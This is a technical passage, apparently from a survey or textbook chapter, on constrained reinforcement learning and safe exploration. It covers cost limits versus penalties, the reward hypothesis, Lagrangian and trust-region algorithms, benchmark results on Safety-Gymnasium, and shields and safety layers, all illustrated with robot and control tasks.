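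Szepesvári grants that randomising can be hard to justify in practice, since a self-driving car that chooses by rolling dice raises questions of accountability. But banning it can sacrifice a lot of reward (half, in this example) and makes the problem harder to solve. With randomised policies, a CMDP with finitely many states and actions is a linear program. Deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is *NP-hard*, which means no known algorithm is fast in every case.

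In this example, the best policy also depends on how likely the agent is to start on the left or the right. If it starts on the left with probability β, and β is above one half, the best p is (2β − 1)/β, which is about 0.33 when β = 0.6 and 0.89 when β = 0.9. An ordinary Markov decision process has a policy that is best from every starting state. Here, starts on the right give the agent more of the second reward than the constraint requires, so it can collect less of that reward when it starts on the left.

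### Choosing a penalty without knowing the risk

Choosing the size of the penalty is a more serious difficulty than slight over-caution, which a designer might accept. Suppose a shortcut adds 1 to the reward and causes a crash once in 1,000 times. A penalty of P per crash lowers the shortcut's expected reward by P/1,000, so it deters the robot only if P is above 1,000. If the shortcut causes a crash once in 50 times, a penalty just above 50 is enough. To rule out the first shortcut, the designer must therefore know its risk beforehand, but the robot is supposed to learn that risk by exploring. With a limit, the designer sets an acceptable crash rate and the algorithm estimates how dangerous each route is.

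This argument is weaker when harm has a price. If a crash costs 400 in repairs and nothing else, 400 is the right penalty however likely a crash is. The shortcut then costs 0.4 in expected repairs and gains 1, so the owner should want the robot to take it, but a strict limit on crashes would prevent that. A limit makes more sense for harms such as injuries, where the designer can name a tolerable frequency more easily than a price, or where a regulator has already set a limit.

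*Position* (2025) argues that deep learning should use constraints instead of fixed penalties, because penalties take a lot of work to tune and turn firm requirements into trade-offs. It also gives an example in which a fixed weight does worse than it does in Szepesvári's. The task is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x below a small threshold. The solution is just above zero, where sin x meets the threshold. But whatever the weight, a weighted sum of the two functions is lowest either at π/2, where sin x far exceeds the threshold, or at zero, which is needlessly cautious. Even at the weight where the two ends tie, the solution scores worse than both.

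When an agent can use every randomised policy, the set of achievable returns and costs is convex, so there is a penalty weight at which the best policy within the limit at least ties with every other policy. If the agent uses a neural network that can represent only some policies, the set may not be convex, and there may be no such weight.

### Penalties on the whole policy

Some methods called penalties do reproduce a limit, because they penalise something other than individual steps. *CSPO* (2026) describes a family of them that adds a penalty of the form

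$$\rho\,\phi\big(V_c(\pi)-d\big)$$

to the quantity the algorithm minimises, where φ is zero as long as the policy is within its limit and ρ sets the strength.

In the two-state example, if φ is the amount by which the expected second reward falls short of zero, any ρ above 1 makes p = 0.75 the only best policy. If φ is the square of that shortfall, the best policy always breaks the limit by 1/(2ρ), which is 0.05 when ρ is 10 and 0.005 when ρ is 100. This agrees with the general pattern in *CSPO*, where smooth penalties usually match the limit exactly only as ρ grows without bound, and a finite ρ is enough only for certain penalties with a kink at the limit, under further conditions. Large values of ρ also magnify the noise in the learning signal and can make the agent overly cautious.

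Neither version is a reward in the ordinary sense, because a reward is assigned to a single step. The shortfall depends on the whole policy, so it can't be computed from the current state and action alone. Like entropy, it is a non-linear function of the policy's visit frequencies.

*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes another approach, by Jiang and colleagues, that adds a running total of cost to the state the agent observes. The reward is unchanged until the run exceeds its budget. The step that exceeds the budget brings a penalty for all the cost so far, and each later step brings a penalty for its own cost. If the budget allows three wall scrapes per run, the first three bring no penalty and the fourth brings a penalty for all four. This sudden jump in the penalty makes the value of a state harder to learn near the budget limit.

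This works for limits that apply within a single run. It doesn't help in the two-state example, because the agent takes the only action that matters before it has anything to remember, and the limit applies to an average over many runs.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward that the agent receives over time. Szepesvári argues that CMDPs directly challenge this hypothesis, at least if it means that one reward function is enough for any problem.

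Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, respond by working out which goals the hypothesis covers. They represent a goal as a ranking of lotteries over histories. A history is a sequence of observations and actions, and a lottery assigns probabilities to histories. They state five axioms for the ranking:

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
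- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: mixing A and B in the same proportion with a third lottery C does not change which of them ranks higher.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step in front of A and B multiplies the difference in value between them by a discount factor for that step.

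The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They guarantee that the expected value of some utility function on whole histories reproduces the ranking. Giving the agent the change in utility at each step turns this function into a reward, but that reward may depend on the whole earlier history. The fifth axiom removes that dependence. Bowling and colleagues prove that a ranking satisfies all five axioms if and only if it comes from a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step. There is a computer-checked version of the theorem in the proof language Lean.

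They then show that constrained goals can break the axioms. In their example, an agent chooses L or R twice, which gives four histories.

| History | Base reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The goal is to maximise the expected base reward while keeping the expected second reward at zero or above. Any lottery that meets this limit ranks above any that doesn't. For example, a fair coin flip between RL and RR ranks above LL for certain. The coin flip has an expected base reward of 0.5 and an expected second reward of 0, so it meets the limit. LL has a higher base reward, 1, but its second reward is −1, so it breaks the limit.

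Mixing each option half and half with RR turns the coin flip into a lottery with a base reward of 0.25 and a second reward of 0.5. It turns LL into a lottery with a base reward of 0.5 and a second reward of 0. Both lotteries meet the limit, so the one containing LL now ranks higher, a reversal that the independence axiom rules out.

For continuity, rank three lotteries: the coin flip between RL and RR, a coin flip between LR and RR, and LR for certain. They rank in that order, because the first two meet the limit and the first has the higher base reward. If we mix any amount of LR into the first lottery, however small, its expected second reward drops below zero, so it falls below the middle lottery. With no LR at all, it ranks above. No mixture is exactly as good as the middle lottery. (The paper uses RR as the worst of the three and describes it as breaking the limit, but by its own table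 RR meets the limit. The example works with LR instead.)

### Does a constrained goal refute the hypothesis?

Bowling and colleagues' theorem strengthens Szepesvári's calculation. Because the theorem holds in both directions, no reward can reproduce a ranking that violates independence. Giving the agent more memory within a run does not help, since without independence no suitable utility function exists even on whole histories.

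They deny only that such a ranking is a goal in the sense the hypothesis requires, and they describe their result as neither a simple affirmation nor a refutation. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) counts the same failure of independence against the hypothesis, because an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a survival budget plainly has a goal. The disagreement is over whether a goal must, by definition, satisfy independence.

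The robot shows why someone might insist on independence. Under a limit of one fall per thousand deliveries, it can take the short way one time in ten but not every time. Suppose it then gets a second job, so that nine-tenths of its deliveries are on a floor with no stairwell. Always taking the short way on the old floor now causes exactly one fall per thousand deliveries overall, which meets the limit and earns more reward, so it becomes the better policy. Nothing about the old floor has changed, but each delivery there is now ten times as dangerous for anyone standing at the bottom of the stairwell.

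If the limit was supposed to express how bad a fall is, this is a good reason to think that it does so poorly. If the limit is a budget, such as the number of falls that an insurer will cover, the reversal is what one would expect. The axioms are therefore a stronger objection to a limit as a statement of values than to a limit as a rule that the designer has to follow. (Whether such a rule counts as part of the agent's objective is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

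Strict safety goals can satisfy independence. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies a preference called "Safety First", under which any chance of a particular disaster makes a lottery worse than every safe one. This preference violates continuity but not independence. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that a ranking that gives up only continuity can be represented by a list of utilities compared in order, as a dictionary orders words letter by letter. For Safety First, two utilities are enough. The agent first minimises the probability of disaster and uses expected return only to break ties. The paper shows that optimal policies for such ranked goals keep many of the convenient properties that optimal policies have under an ordinary scalar reward but lose in CMDPs.

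The drawback is that the smallest reduction in risk outweighs any gain in return. If the corridors carried a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster and the mail room carried none, a Safety First robot would never make a delivery. A CMDP with a limit of one in a million would let it make deliveries. In real environments, two policies are rarely equally safe, so without some tolerance, return would hardly ever affect the choice between them.

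### Tasks that depend on memory or on what is possible

Rewards also fail to express some goals other than safety limits. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider tasks that a designer might specify as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. They prove that each type includes tasks that no reward can express if it depends only on the current state and action. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions is acceptable.

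A smaller example has two states and two actions, and the agent should choose a different action in each state, so two policies are acceptable. If a reward makes both policies optimal, then each action is optimal in each state, so choosing the same action in both states is optimal too.

Abel and colleagues also tested how common such tasks are. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, rewards could express only some of the sets, and fewer when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a known, finite environment or reports that none exists.

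Adding memory solves the two-state task, because if the state includes what the agent did in the other state, the reward can depend on whether the two actions differ. Bowling and colleagues point out that the task breaks only the fifth axiom.

Whether a reward can express a goal also depends on whether it must only single out the best policy or rank all policies correctly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that for any single deterministic policy, some reward makes that policy optimal. But learning algorithms seldom find the optimal policy in a complex environment, so Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank imperfect policies correctly too. By that standard, a reward can express a goal that combines several rewards only if the goal is equivalent to a weighted sum of them. It therefore cannot express a goal with a safety limit, except in trivial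 cases such as a limit that every policy meets. The theorem does not show that a fixed reward can fail even to single out the best policy, but Szepesvári's example does.

Skalse and Abate find a similar obstacle for risk aversion. A designer might prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, although the second has the higher average. Economists model this preference by maximising a curved function of the payoff. In reinforcement learning, the payoff is a reward's return, and applying one of the standard curved functions to it gives a new quantity to maximise. Skalse and Abate prove that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, no other reward on states and actions has a return equal to that quantity on every conceivable trajectory.

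Their third class of tasks is especially relevant to exploration. For example, the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state" requires the agent to keep a way back open, but not to take it. Unlike an ordinary reward, which depends on what happens, this instruction depends on what the particular environment's transitions make possible.

A designer who knows the building can list every place the robot can't return from and attach a penalty to each. Skalse and Abate prove that a task of this type always has an equivalent reward in any one environment, but that no single reward works in all environments unless the task doesn't actually depend on the environment. If a robot with a penalty for the bottom of the stairwell moves to a building where the stairwell has a ramp and the fire doors lock behind it, the old penalty will keep it out of a harmless place but won't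 stop it from going through the doors. Abel and colleagues similarly prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments and still have none that works in all of them.

To write out the penalties, a designer would already need the knowledge that the agent is exploring to collect, and the same is true of a fixed reward for coverage. Other kinds of algorithm can still pursue such goals, and Skalse and Abate cite several.

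### Limits on averages, on probabilities and on every step

So far the limit has applied to expected total cost, but Wachi and colleagues describe seven formulations, and a policy that is safe under one can be unsafe under another. Suppose one robot scrapes a wall once in every ten runs. Another runs perfectly 9,999 times in 10,000 and scrapes walls 1,000 times in the remaining run. Both average 0.1 scrapes per run, so a limit on expected cost cannot distinguish them. A limit on the probability of any scrape is easier for the second robot to meet, because its chance is 0.01% per run and the first robot's is 10%. A rule that no run may include more than one scrape allows the first robot and excludes the second.

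If cost is the number of time steps spent in unsafe states, a limit on expected cost also limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, because that probability is at most the expected number of steps. Keeping the expected number below 0.001 therefore keeps the probability below 0.001. But such a limit can be far stricter than necessary. If a robot falls down the stairs in one run in a hundred and lies at the bottom for 50 time steps, the expected number is 0.5, although the probability is only 0.01.

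If the state records whether the robot has already fallen and only the first unsafe step counts, the expected count equals the probability of at least one unsafe step. The problem is then again a CMDP with a limit on expected cost. The best policy may still have to randomise, so the difficulty with fixed penalties remains.

Stricter formulations require the cost to stay below a threshold at every step with certainty. For the delivery robot, a ban on falls rules out the short way, even on one delivery in a million. A designer who knows which actions carry a risk can remove them and let the agent maximise return with the rest, and the agent doesn't need to randomise. In a known building with finitely many states and actions, a large enough penalty leads to the same policy as this strict limit, provided that some policy carries no risk.

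How large the penalty must be depends on the risks. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) proves that a suitable reward can have the same optimal policy as a problem with hard constraints, but the result depends on a parameter that is difficult to estimate without prior knowledge. It also rules out extra rewards for progress towards the goal, which leaves the agent with so little feedback that the design is impractical, according to the paper.

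The strict formulations also cover a fixed budget for each run. Wachi and colleagues show that keeping a run's total cost within a budget is equivalent to requiring that no step cost more than the remaining budget. A robot that is allowed three scrapes and has already had two may take an action that causes at most one more. To apply the rule, the robot has to track its remaining budget, which is the same kind of memory that Jiang and colleagues add to the state. It also has to know, before it acts, the most that the action could cost. Wachi and colleagues note that limits which must hold with certainty are usually safer than limits on averages, but lead to a lower return.

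## Learning a policy under a cost limit

Most algorithms for constrained problems adjust the weight on harm while the agent learns, because a fixed weight often doesn't have the same effect as a limit. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of test environments for this kind of learning, gives the example of a self-driving car that pays a fine for each collision. The designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

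### One update of the Lagrangian method

The fine plays the part of the Lagrange multiplier in Szepesvári's example. The *Lagrangian method* searches for a policy π and a weight λ together by solving

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;\; V_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(V_c(\pi)-d\big)$$

where d is the cost limit. Each round of training has four steps.

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes, recording reward and cost separately.
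2. Use the data to train two *critics*, networks that predict how much return and how much cost will follow an action.
3. Adjust the policy a little to raise the predicted return minus λ times the predicted cost.
4. Add η × (measured cost − d) to λ, where η is a step size, and set λ to zero if the result is negative.

Suppose the weight λ is 1, the step size is 0.05, the limit is 25 and the agent has just averaged a cost of 60 per episode. The new weight is 1 + 0.05 × (60 − 25) = 2.75, so in the next round one unit of cost cancels 2.75 units of reward. If the average cost had been 15, the weight would have fallen by 0.5. If the agent stays below the limit for long enough, the weight reaches zero and the agent optimizes only reward.

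In Szepesvári's two-state example, the weight λ never settles if the agent switches to the best policy for each new weight. When λ is below 1, the agent always moves, which misses the requirement by 0.6 and raises λ by 0.6η. When λ is above 1, the agent always stays, which exceeds the requirement by 0.2 and lowers λ by 0.2η. To keep λ near 1, the agent must stay in three rounds for every round in which it moves, so on average it stays 75% of the time, which is the right answer. But the latest policy is always one of these two extremes, and always moving breaks the limit.

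### Why the weight lags behind the cost

A neural-network policy changes gradually, so it doesn't jump between extremes like this, but its cost still tends to swing above and below the limit. The table continues the first example with a plausible series of costs.

| Round | Measured cost | Weight after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 45 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 30 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 15 | 3.50 |
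| 5 | 10 | 2.75 |
| 6 | 20 | 2.50 |
| 7 | 35 | 3.00 |

The weight is a running total of past excess cost, so it keeps rising in rounds 2 and 3 even though the cost is coming down. It peaks just as the cost reaches the limit, and the agent then becomes more cautious than it needs to be. The weight falls while the cost is below 25, until it is too low to keep the cost under the limit. A smaller step size would make the swings gentler, but the agent would take longer to come under the limit.

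*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) suggests another cause of the swings. An agent that has trained mostly over or near the limit has little data about safer behaviour, so its predictions of the return from such behaviour can be unreliable. Liu et al. expect the problem to be worse for off-policy algorithms, which reuse data from older policies.

Several methods try to correct the policy faster. Achiam's doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), uses a *PID controller* from control engineering, which combines terms for the accumulated error, the present error and the error's rate of change. The standard method uses only the first. With a coefficient of 0.05 on the present error, a cost of 60 immediately adds 1.75 to the weight, and this addition disappears once the cost is back at the limit of 25. In Achiam's experiments, the present-error term damped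 the oscillations in both cost and return, and the rate-of-change term could prevent the cost from overshooting the limit.

*CSPO* adds extra weight only while the policy is over the limit. The extra weight is small when a small change in the policy would alter the cost a great deal, to avoid overshooting, and large when the cost would barely respond. It is zero inside the limit, so it does not change which policies solve the original problem.

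Liu and colleagues guide the policy more directly. When the cost critic predicts that an action is unsafe, their algorithm tries small random changes to the action, looks for one with a lower predicted cost, and trains the policy towards it. This correction does not weaken once the policy is safe, so it applies at full strength if the policy becomes unsafe again. The agent still executes its own actions during training, whereas a safety filter would replace the unsafe ones. On several standard tasks, the method substantially reduced violations and oscillations, with similar or better returns.

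Penalty methods do without a separately learned weight. IPO uses a logarithmic barrier that grows without bound as the cost approaches the limit, so it needs a starting policy that is already within the limit. P3O penalises only the excess over the limit. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that a penalty of P3O's kind gives the agent no reason to keep away from the limit until it has crossed it. Their method, IP3O, also pays a bonus for staying below the limit, of size

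$$\alpha\left(1-e^{-x/\alpha}\right)$$

where x is how far below the limit the cost is. With α = 0.5, the bonus is 0.43 for being one unit below and 0.50 for being ten units below, so the agent gains almost nothing from extreme caution.

With a limit, the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty for harm, but these methods still need tuning to suit the task. When Hazra and colleagues lowered α from 0.5 to 0.1 on two running tasks, the agent earned more reward but frequently broke the limit. CSPO has a similar setting for the strength of its corrections, which the researchers fixed at 0.85 for running tasks and 0.3 for navigation.

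### Constrained policy optimisation

*Constrained policy optimisation* (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, restricts each policy update instead of waiting for a weight to catch up. Given the current policy π_k, it looks for the policy with the highest estimated return that satisfies two conditions. The new policy must be close to the old one, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their action probabilities. This neighbourhood is the *trust region*. The estimated cost of the new policy must also be within the limit:

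$$V_c(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_c(s,a)\big]\;\le\; d$$

Here A_c(s,a) is the *cost advantage* of an action, the extra cost that follows it compared with the old policy's average choice in the same state. If the old policy's cost is 22 and the limit is 25, the update may raise the cost by at most an estimated 3.

The formula would be exact if it averaged over the states that the new policy visits. But the algorithm has data only from the old policy, so the estimate is reliable only for small policy changes, which is why CPO needs the trust region. According to Achiam, CPO was the first algorithm for constrained deep reinforcement learning to guarantee that the policy nearly meets the limit at every iteration. If no policy in the trust region meets the limit, CPO ignores reward and takes a *recovery step*, which reduces cost as much as possible.

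Recovery steps can leave the agent stuck. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) gives an example with a cost limit of zero. Reaching a second state earns a reward, but one of the actions available there causes harm, so the ideal policy goes there and avoids that action. As long as the policy might still take the harmful action, CPO never raises the probability of going to the second state, because that would increase the expected cost. If the agent initially goes there half the time, it can never earn more than half the best return.

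### Safety Gym

*Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration. Safety Gym, released with the paper, let researchers compare algorithms on the same tasks. It had three simulated robots: Point, which moves on a plane, Car, which has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot could attempt three tasks (reaching a goal, pressing a button or pushing an object) at two levels of difficulty. When a robot ran into the clutter that filled the rooms, the environment reported a cost separately from the reward.

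OpenAI compared algorithms by average return, average cost per episode and average cost over all of training. The average cost over training is the most direct measure of safe exploration.

In the first results, Lagrangian methods outperformed CPO even though CPO had the stronger guarantee, which overturned an earlier finding. This comparison led Achiam to switch from CPO to the PID version of the Lagrangian method. The algorithms had little trouble with the easiest tasks, but OpenAI thought the hardest might be beyond the techniques of the time.

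### Results on Safety-Gymnasium

Safety-Gymnasium, which Jiaming Ji and colleagues released in 2023, extends Safety Gym and has replaced it as the usual benchmark. Besides the navigation tasks, it has velocity tasks, in which simulated robots such as Ant and Humanoid should run forward without exceeding a speed limit. Researchers usually set the cost limit at 25 per episode. In a 1,000-step episode with a cost of 1 for each unsafe step, this allows the robot to be unsafe 2.5% of the time.

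*CSPO* compared twelve methods on nine tasks, with five training runs each. The table shows average returns on the four navigation tasks, with average costs in brackets. PPO-Lag combines the Lagrangian method with PPO, a common algorithm for training neural-network policies.

| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lag | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal | 27.1 (24.0) | 27.7 (26.8) | 26.7 (27.4) |
| PointGoal | 23.8 (23.7) | 21.8 (22.0) | 22.6 (26.9) |
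| PointButton | 10.2 (24.4) | 9.1 (24.1) | 7.0 (25.0) |
| CarButton | 0.7 (23.4) | 0.5 (25.8) | 0.9 (33.3) |

CSPO stayed within the limit on all nine tasks and PPO-Lag on five. Their returns often differ by no more than the variation between training runs, so CSPO's clearer advantage is that it meets the limit more reliably. But on HalfCheetah, a running task, CSPO earned a return of 2,008, while FOCOPS, an older trust-region method, earned 2,871 and also met the limit.

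*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* reports larger gains over older methods. On the CarGoal1 task, its algorithm, UCP, earned a reward of 33.3 at a cost of 11.0, while PPO-Lag earned 14.8 at a cost of 22.6. On CarPush1, UCP earned 11.3, and none of the seven older methods earned more than 1.0. But much of this lead comes from a better underlying learning algorithm. A plain Lagrangian agent with the same kind of critic earned 36.7 on CarGoal1 at a cost of 19.2, which is better than UCP's result by the benchmark's criteria.

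Results from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same method. PPO-Lag earned a reward of 607 on the Hopper running task in *CSPO* and 1,394 in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a faster benchmark, modelled on Safety-Gymnasium, so that researchers can do more runs and tune more carefully. On a single graphics processor, the paper's whole evaluation takes two weeks instead of nearly a year.

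They tested seven constrained methods on eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, and no method was best in all 24 cases. PPO-Lag met the cost limit of 25 in 96% of cases but had the highest return among safe methods in only two. P3O had the highest return among safe methods in eight cases but met the limit in only 71%. Another method, which subtracts cost from reward with a fixed weight, met the limit on 88% of tasks at the easiest level, 38% at the middle level and 25% at the hardest, as one would expect if the right weight depends on the environment.

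Tuning can change how methods rank. On a pushing task, Tomilin and colleagues lowered a PPO setting unrelated to safety, and the returns of three methods, including PPO-Lag, rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, overtaking FOCOPS, which had been ahead of them. All the methods did worse with camera images than with direct measurements of the robot's state and surroundings. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned a useful policy from images, even without a cost limit.

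### Learning the limit by breaking it

The Lagrangian weight rises only after the agent has exceeded its limit. Suppose the delivery robot uses this method with a limit of one fall per thousand deliveries and a starting weight of zero. The short way earns about 0.73 more per delivery but causes a fall once in a hundred deliveries, so the corridors become the better choice when the weight passes 0.73 ÷ 0.01 = 73. If the robot updates the weight after every 100 deliveries with a step size of 1,000, the weight rises by 9 per batch on average. The robot therefore takes about nine batches to change route, and falls about nine times in that period.

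While the robot keeps to the corridors, the weight drops by 1 per batch. Once the weight is below 73, the short way is again the better choice, and the robot goes back to it. In the long run, the robot takes the short way in about one batch in ten, which is as often as the limit allows. A larger step size would reduce the number of falls at the start, but not this long-run rate.

Rare harm also makes the measurements noisy. If the robot takes the short way 100 times, there is a 37% chance that it never falls. In that case the weight goes down, even though the robot is running ten times the permitted risk. A single fall in those 100 trips gives a measured rate ten times the permitted one. *CSPO* acknowledges that its corrections have a related weakness, because they depend on estimates that become noisy when costs are sparse.

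CPO's guarantee doesn't avoid the problem, because it depends on cost estimates that the agent has to learn from experience. The guarantee also helps only once the policy is within the limit, and a random initial policy often exceeds it.

Published results mostly describe the end of training. The table in *CSPO* gives costs averaged over the last 100 rounds, and the paper counts how often each method breaks its limit only after 30% of training is over. Tomilin and colleagues report violations during training, but their main comparison uses the final policies. Wagner and colleagues exclude safe exploration from their aims and assume that training happens in simulation or somewhere that can contain the harm.

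This is a reasonable assumption for most current uses, but it leaves out agents that have to train in the real world, the case for which Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym. Wagner and colleagues train each policy for 20 million steps, or 20,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. An agent that kept to a cost of exactly 25 per episode would still accumulate a cost of 500,000 over that training. This may be acceptable for a robot that brushes against clutter, but not for one that works near people.

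### Limiting the excess in each episode

A limit on average cost permits rare, severe harm, as with the two robots that scraped walls. The remedy in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* is to limit the expected excess over a budget b,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;C-b)\big]$$

where C is the total cost of an episode. With a budget of 25, an agent with a cost of 25 in every episode has no excess, while one with no cost in half of them and 50 in the others has an average excess of 12.5. Savings in good episodes can no longer pay for bad ones.

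UCP is still a Lagrangian method, but it adjusts its weight according to this excess instead of the average cost. The agent's state includes the remaining budget, and the critic predicts the distribution of future costs instead of their average. Each training episode uses a random budget between 0 and 30, so the designer can choose the budget afterwards without retraining. On CarGoal1, raising the budget from 0 to 25 increased the return from 26.2 to 33.3.

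The table compares versions of the agent on CarGoal1, all with a budget of 25.

| What the agent limits | Return | Average cost | Episodes over budget | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost, plain Lagrangian | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
| Average cost, random budgets in training | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Excess, random budgets in training (UCP) | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
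| Excess, trained for this budget only | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

UCP goes over budget about a third as often as the plain Lagrangian agent, and by much less when it does, but earns about 9% less return. Training for a single budget almost eliminates the violations but lowers return further. UCP's benefit varies between tasks. On Walker2d, a running task, UCP exceeded the budget in 22.9% of episodes, compared with 33.8% for the plain Lagrangian agent. Its average cost in those episodes was 29.8, compared with 62.9 for the Lagrangian agent.

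Separate budgets for different kinds of harm can also help. In CarGoal2, the total cost combines the costs of entering hazard zones, touching vases and knocking them into motion. UCP earned a reward of 14.2 at a total cost of 12.5 with a budget of 15 for each kind of harm, and a reward of 12.5 at a total cost of 17.2 with a single budget.

### Aiming for no violations at all

Wagner and colleagues argue that no positive limit makes sense for collisions with people. But setting the limit to zero works badly in the standard algorithms. Measured cost can't be negative, so the Lagrangian weight can never decrease, and the result depends heavily on the weight's initial value. CPO rarely meets a limit of zero, so it spends much of its time on recovery steps that don't improve task performance.

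For each update, their method, SB-TRPO, computes the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region but requires only a fixed fraction of it, 75% in their main experiments. This leaves the update room to increase reward. Requiring 100% would give CPO again. In the two-state example, the lower requirement lets the agent learn to avoid only the harmful action rather than the whole state. Wagner and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions and exact calculations, the idealised method converges to zero cost and the best return possible at that cost, provided that some policy is perfectly safe.

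The experiments tested SB-TRPO on the harder, level-2 versions of the navigation tasks and on two velocity tasks, with the cost limit set to zero for every method. The table gives the average return and the share of episodes with no violations on the two goal tasks, which were hardest for SB-TRPO. TRPO-Lag combines the Lagrangian weight with trust-region updates.

| Method | Point Goal | Car Goal |
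|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 (68%) | 2.1 (66%) |
| PPO-Lag | 2.8 (47%) | 2.6 (45%) |
| TRPO-Lag | 0.1 (79%) | 0.3 (75%) |
| CPO | −1.5 (86%) | −0.9 (82%) |

CPO is safer here but fails at the task. Its returns are negative because it ends up farther from the goals. SB-TRPO balances safety and reward better, and on the Hopper velocity task it completed nearly every episode without a violation. On Car Goal, however, it still broke a cost limit of zero in one out of three episodes after training. Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to sparse cost signals and noisy estimates, which affect all these methods, and recommend adding separate safeguards when the policy is deployed.

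## Blocking unsafe actions during exploration

An agent that learns to stay within a cost limit usually has to exceed it first. A safety filter can prevent harm from the first action because it doesn't depend on what the policy has learned. It checks each action the policy proposes and replaces unsafe ones before they reach the environment, leaving the reward unchanged. Because the policy may start out untrained, the filter has to supply all the information about which actions are unsafe. That information can come from a formal model, recorded data or a person watching.

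### Shields computed in advance

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute the filter, which they call a *shield*, before learning starts. The designer supplies a coarse model of the environment and a rule, such as "the tank never overflows", written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. The model lists each action's possible outcomes but not their probabilities. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game in which the agent picks actions and the environment picks any outcome the model allows. It finds the states from which the agent can obey the rule forever, and the shield permits an action only if every possible outcome is one of those states.

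Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states, and its solution forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. A filter that looked only one second ahead would let the valve open at 97 litres, and the tank could then overflow before the valve was allowed to close. The agent can still learn which water levels save the most energy.

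For the delivery robot, the model would be a floor plan that marks where a wheel could slip. The shield would block any move onto the landing, so the robot would use the corridors from its first delivery onward and never fall.

The guarantee holds for any learning algorithm, as long as the model includes everything that can really happen. If the model assumes dry corridors and someone mops the floor, the guarantee no longer applies. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks no more than it must, because each blocked action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model. A vaguer model is consistent with more environments, so the shield generally blocks more actions.

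### A safety layer learned from records

Engineers often have records of how a machine behaves but no model they could turn into a game. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, use such records to train a network that predicts how much each action will change a measured quantity, such as a temperature or the distance to a wall. Here the cost is the current level of that quantity, which must stay below a limit at every step. If the cost is now c and the policy proposes action a, the predicted next cost is c + g·a, where g is the sensitivity that the network gives for the present state. The *safety layer* then finds the nearest action whose predicted cost is within the limit C:

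$$a_{\text{safe}} = a-\lambda g,\qquad \lambda=\max\left(0,\ \frac{c+g\cdot a-C}{g\cdot g}\right)$$

Suppose the current cost is 0.8, the sensitivity is 0.5, the limit is 1.0 and the policy proposes an action of 1. The predicted cost is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, which is 0.3 over the limit. So λ is 0.3 ÷ 0.5² = 1.2, and the layer changes the action to 1 − 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.4, which lowers the predicted cost to 1.0. A proposed action of 0.3 would pass unchanged. When an action has several components, the layer changes it only in the direction that affects the cost, so a robot driving diagonally at a wall can keep its speed along the wall.

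Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks, in which an agent steers a ball inside a box or a spaceship between walls. They first trained the network on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. With the layer in place, the agent then had no violations in ten training runs on each task. They also tried penalising the agent for coming near a wall, but all six widths they tried for the penalty zone led to many violations. In the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the safety layer learned to reach the target, because the others kept hitting walls, which ended the episode.

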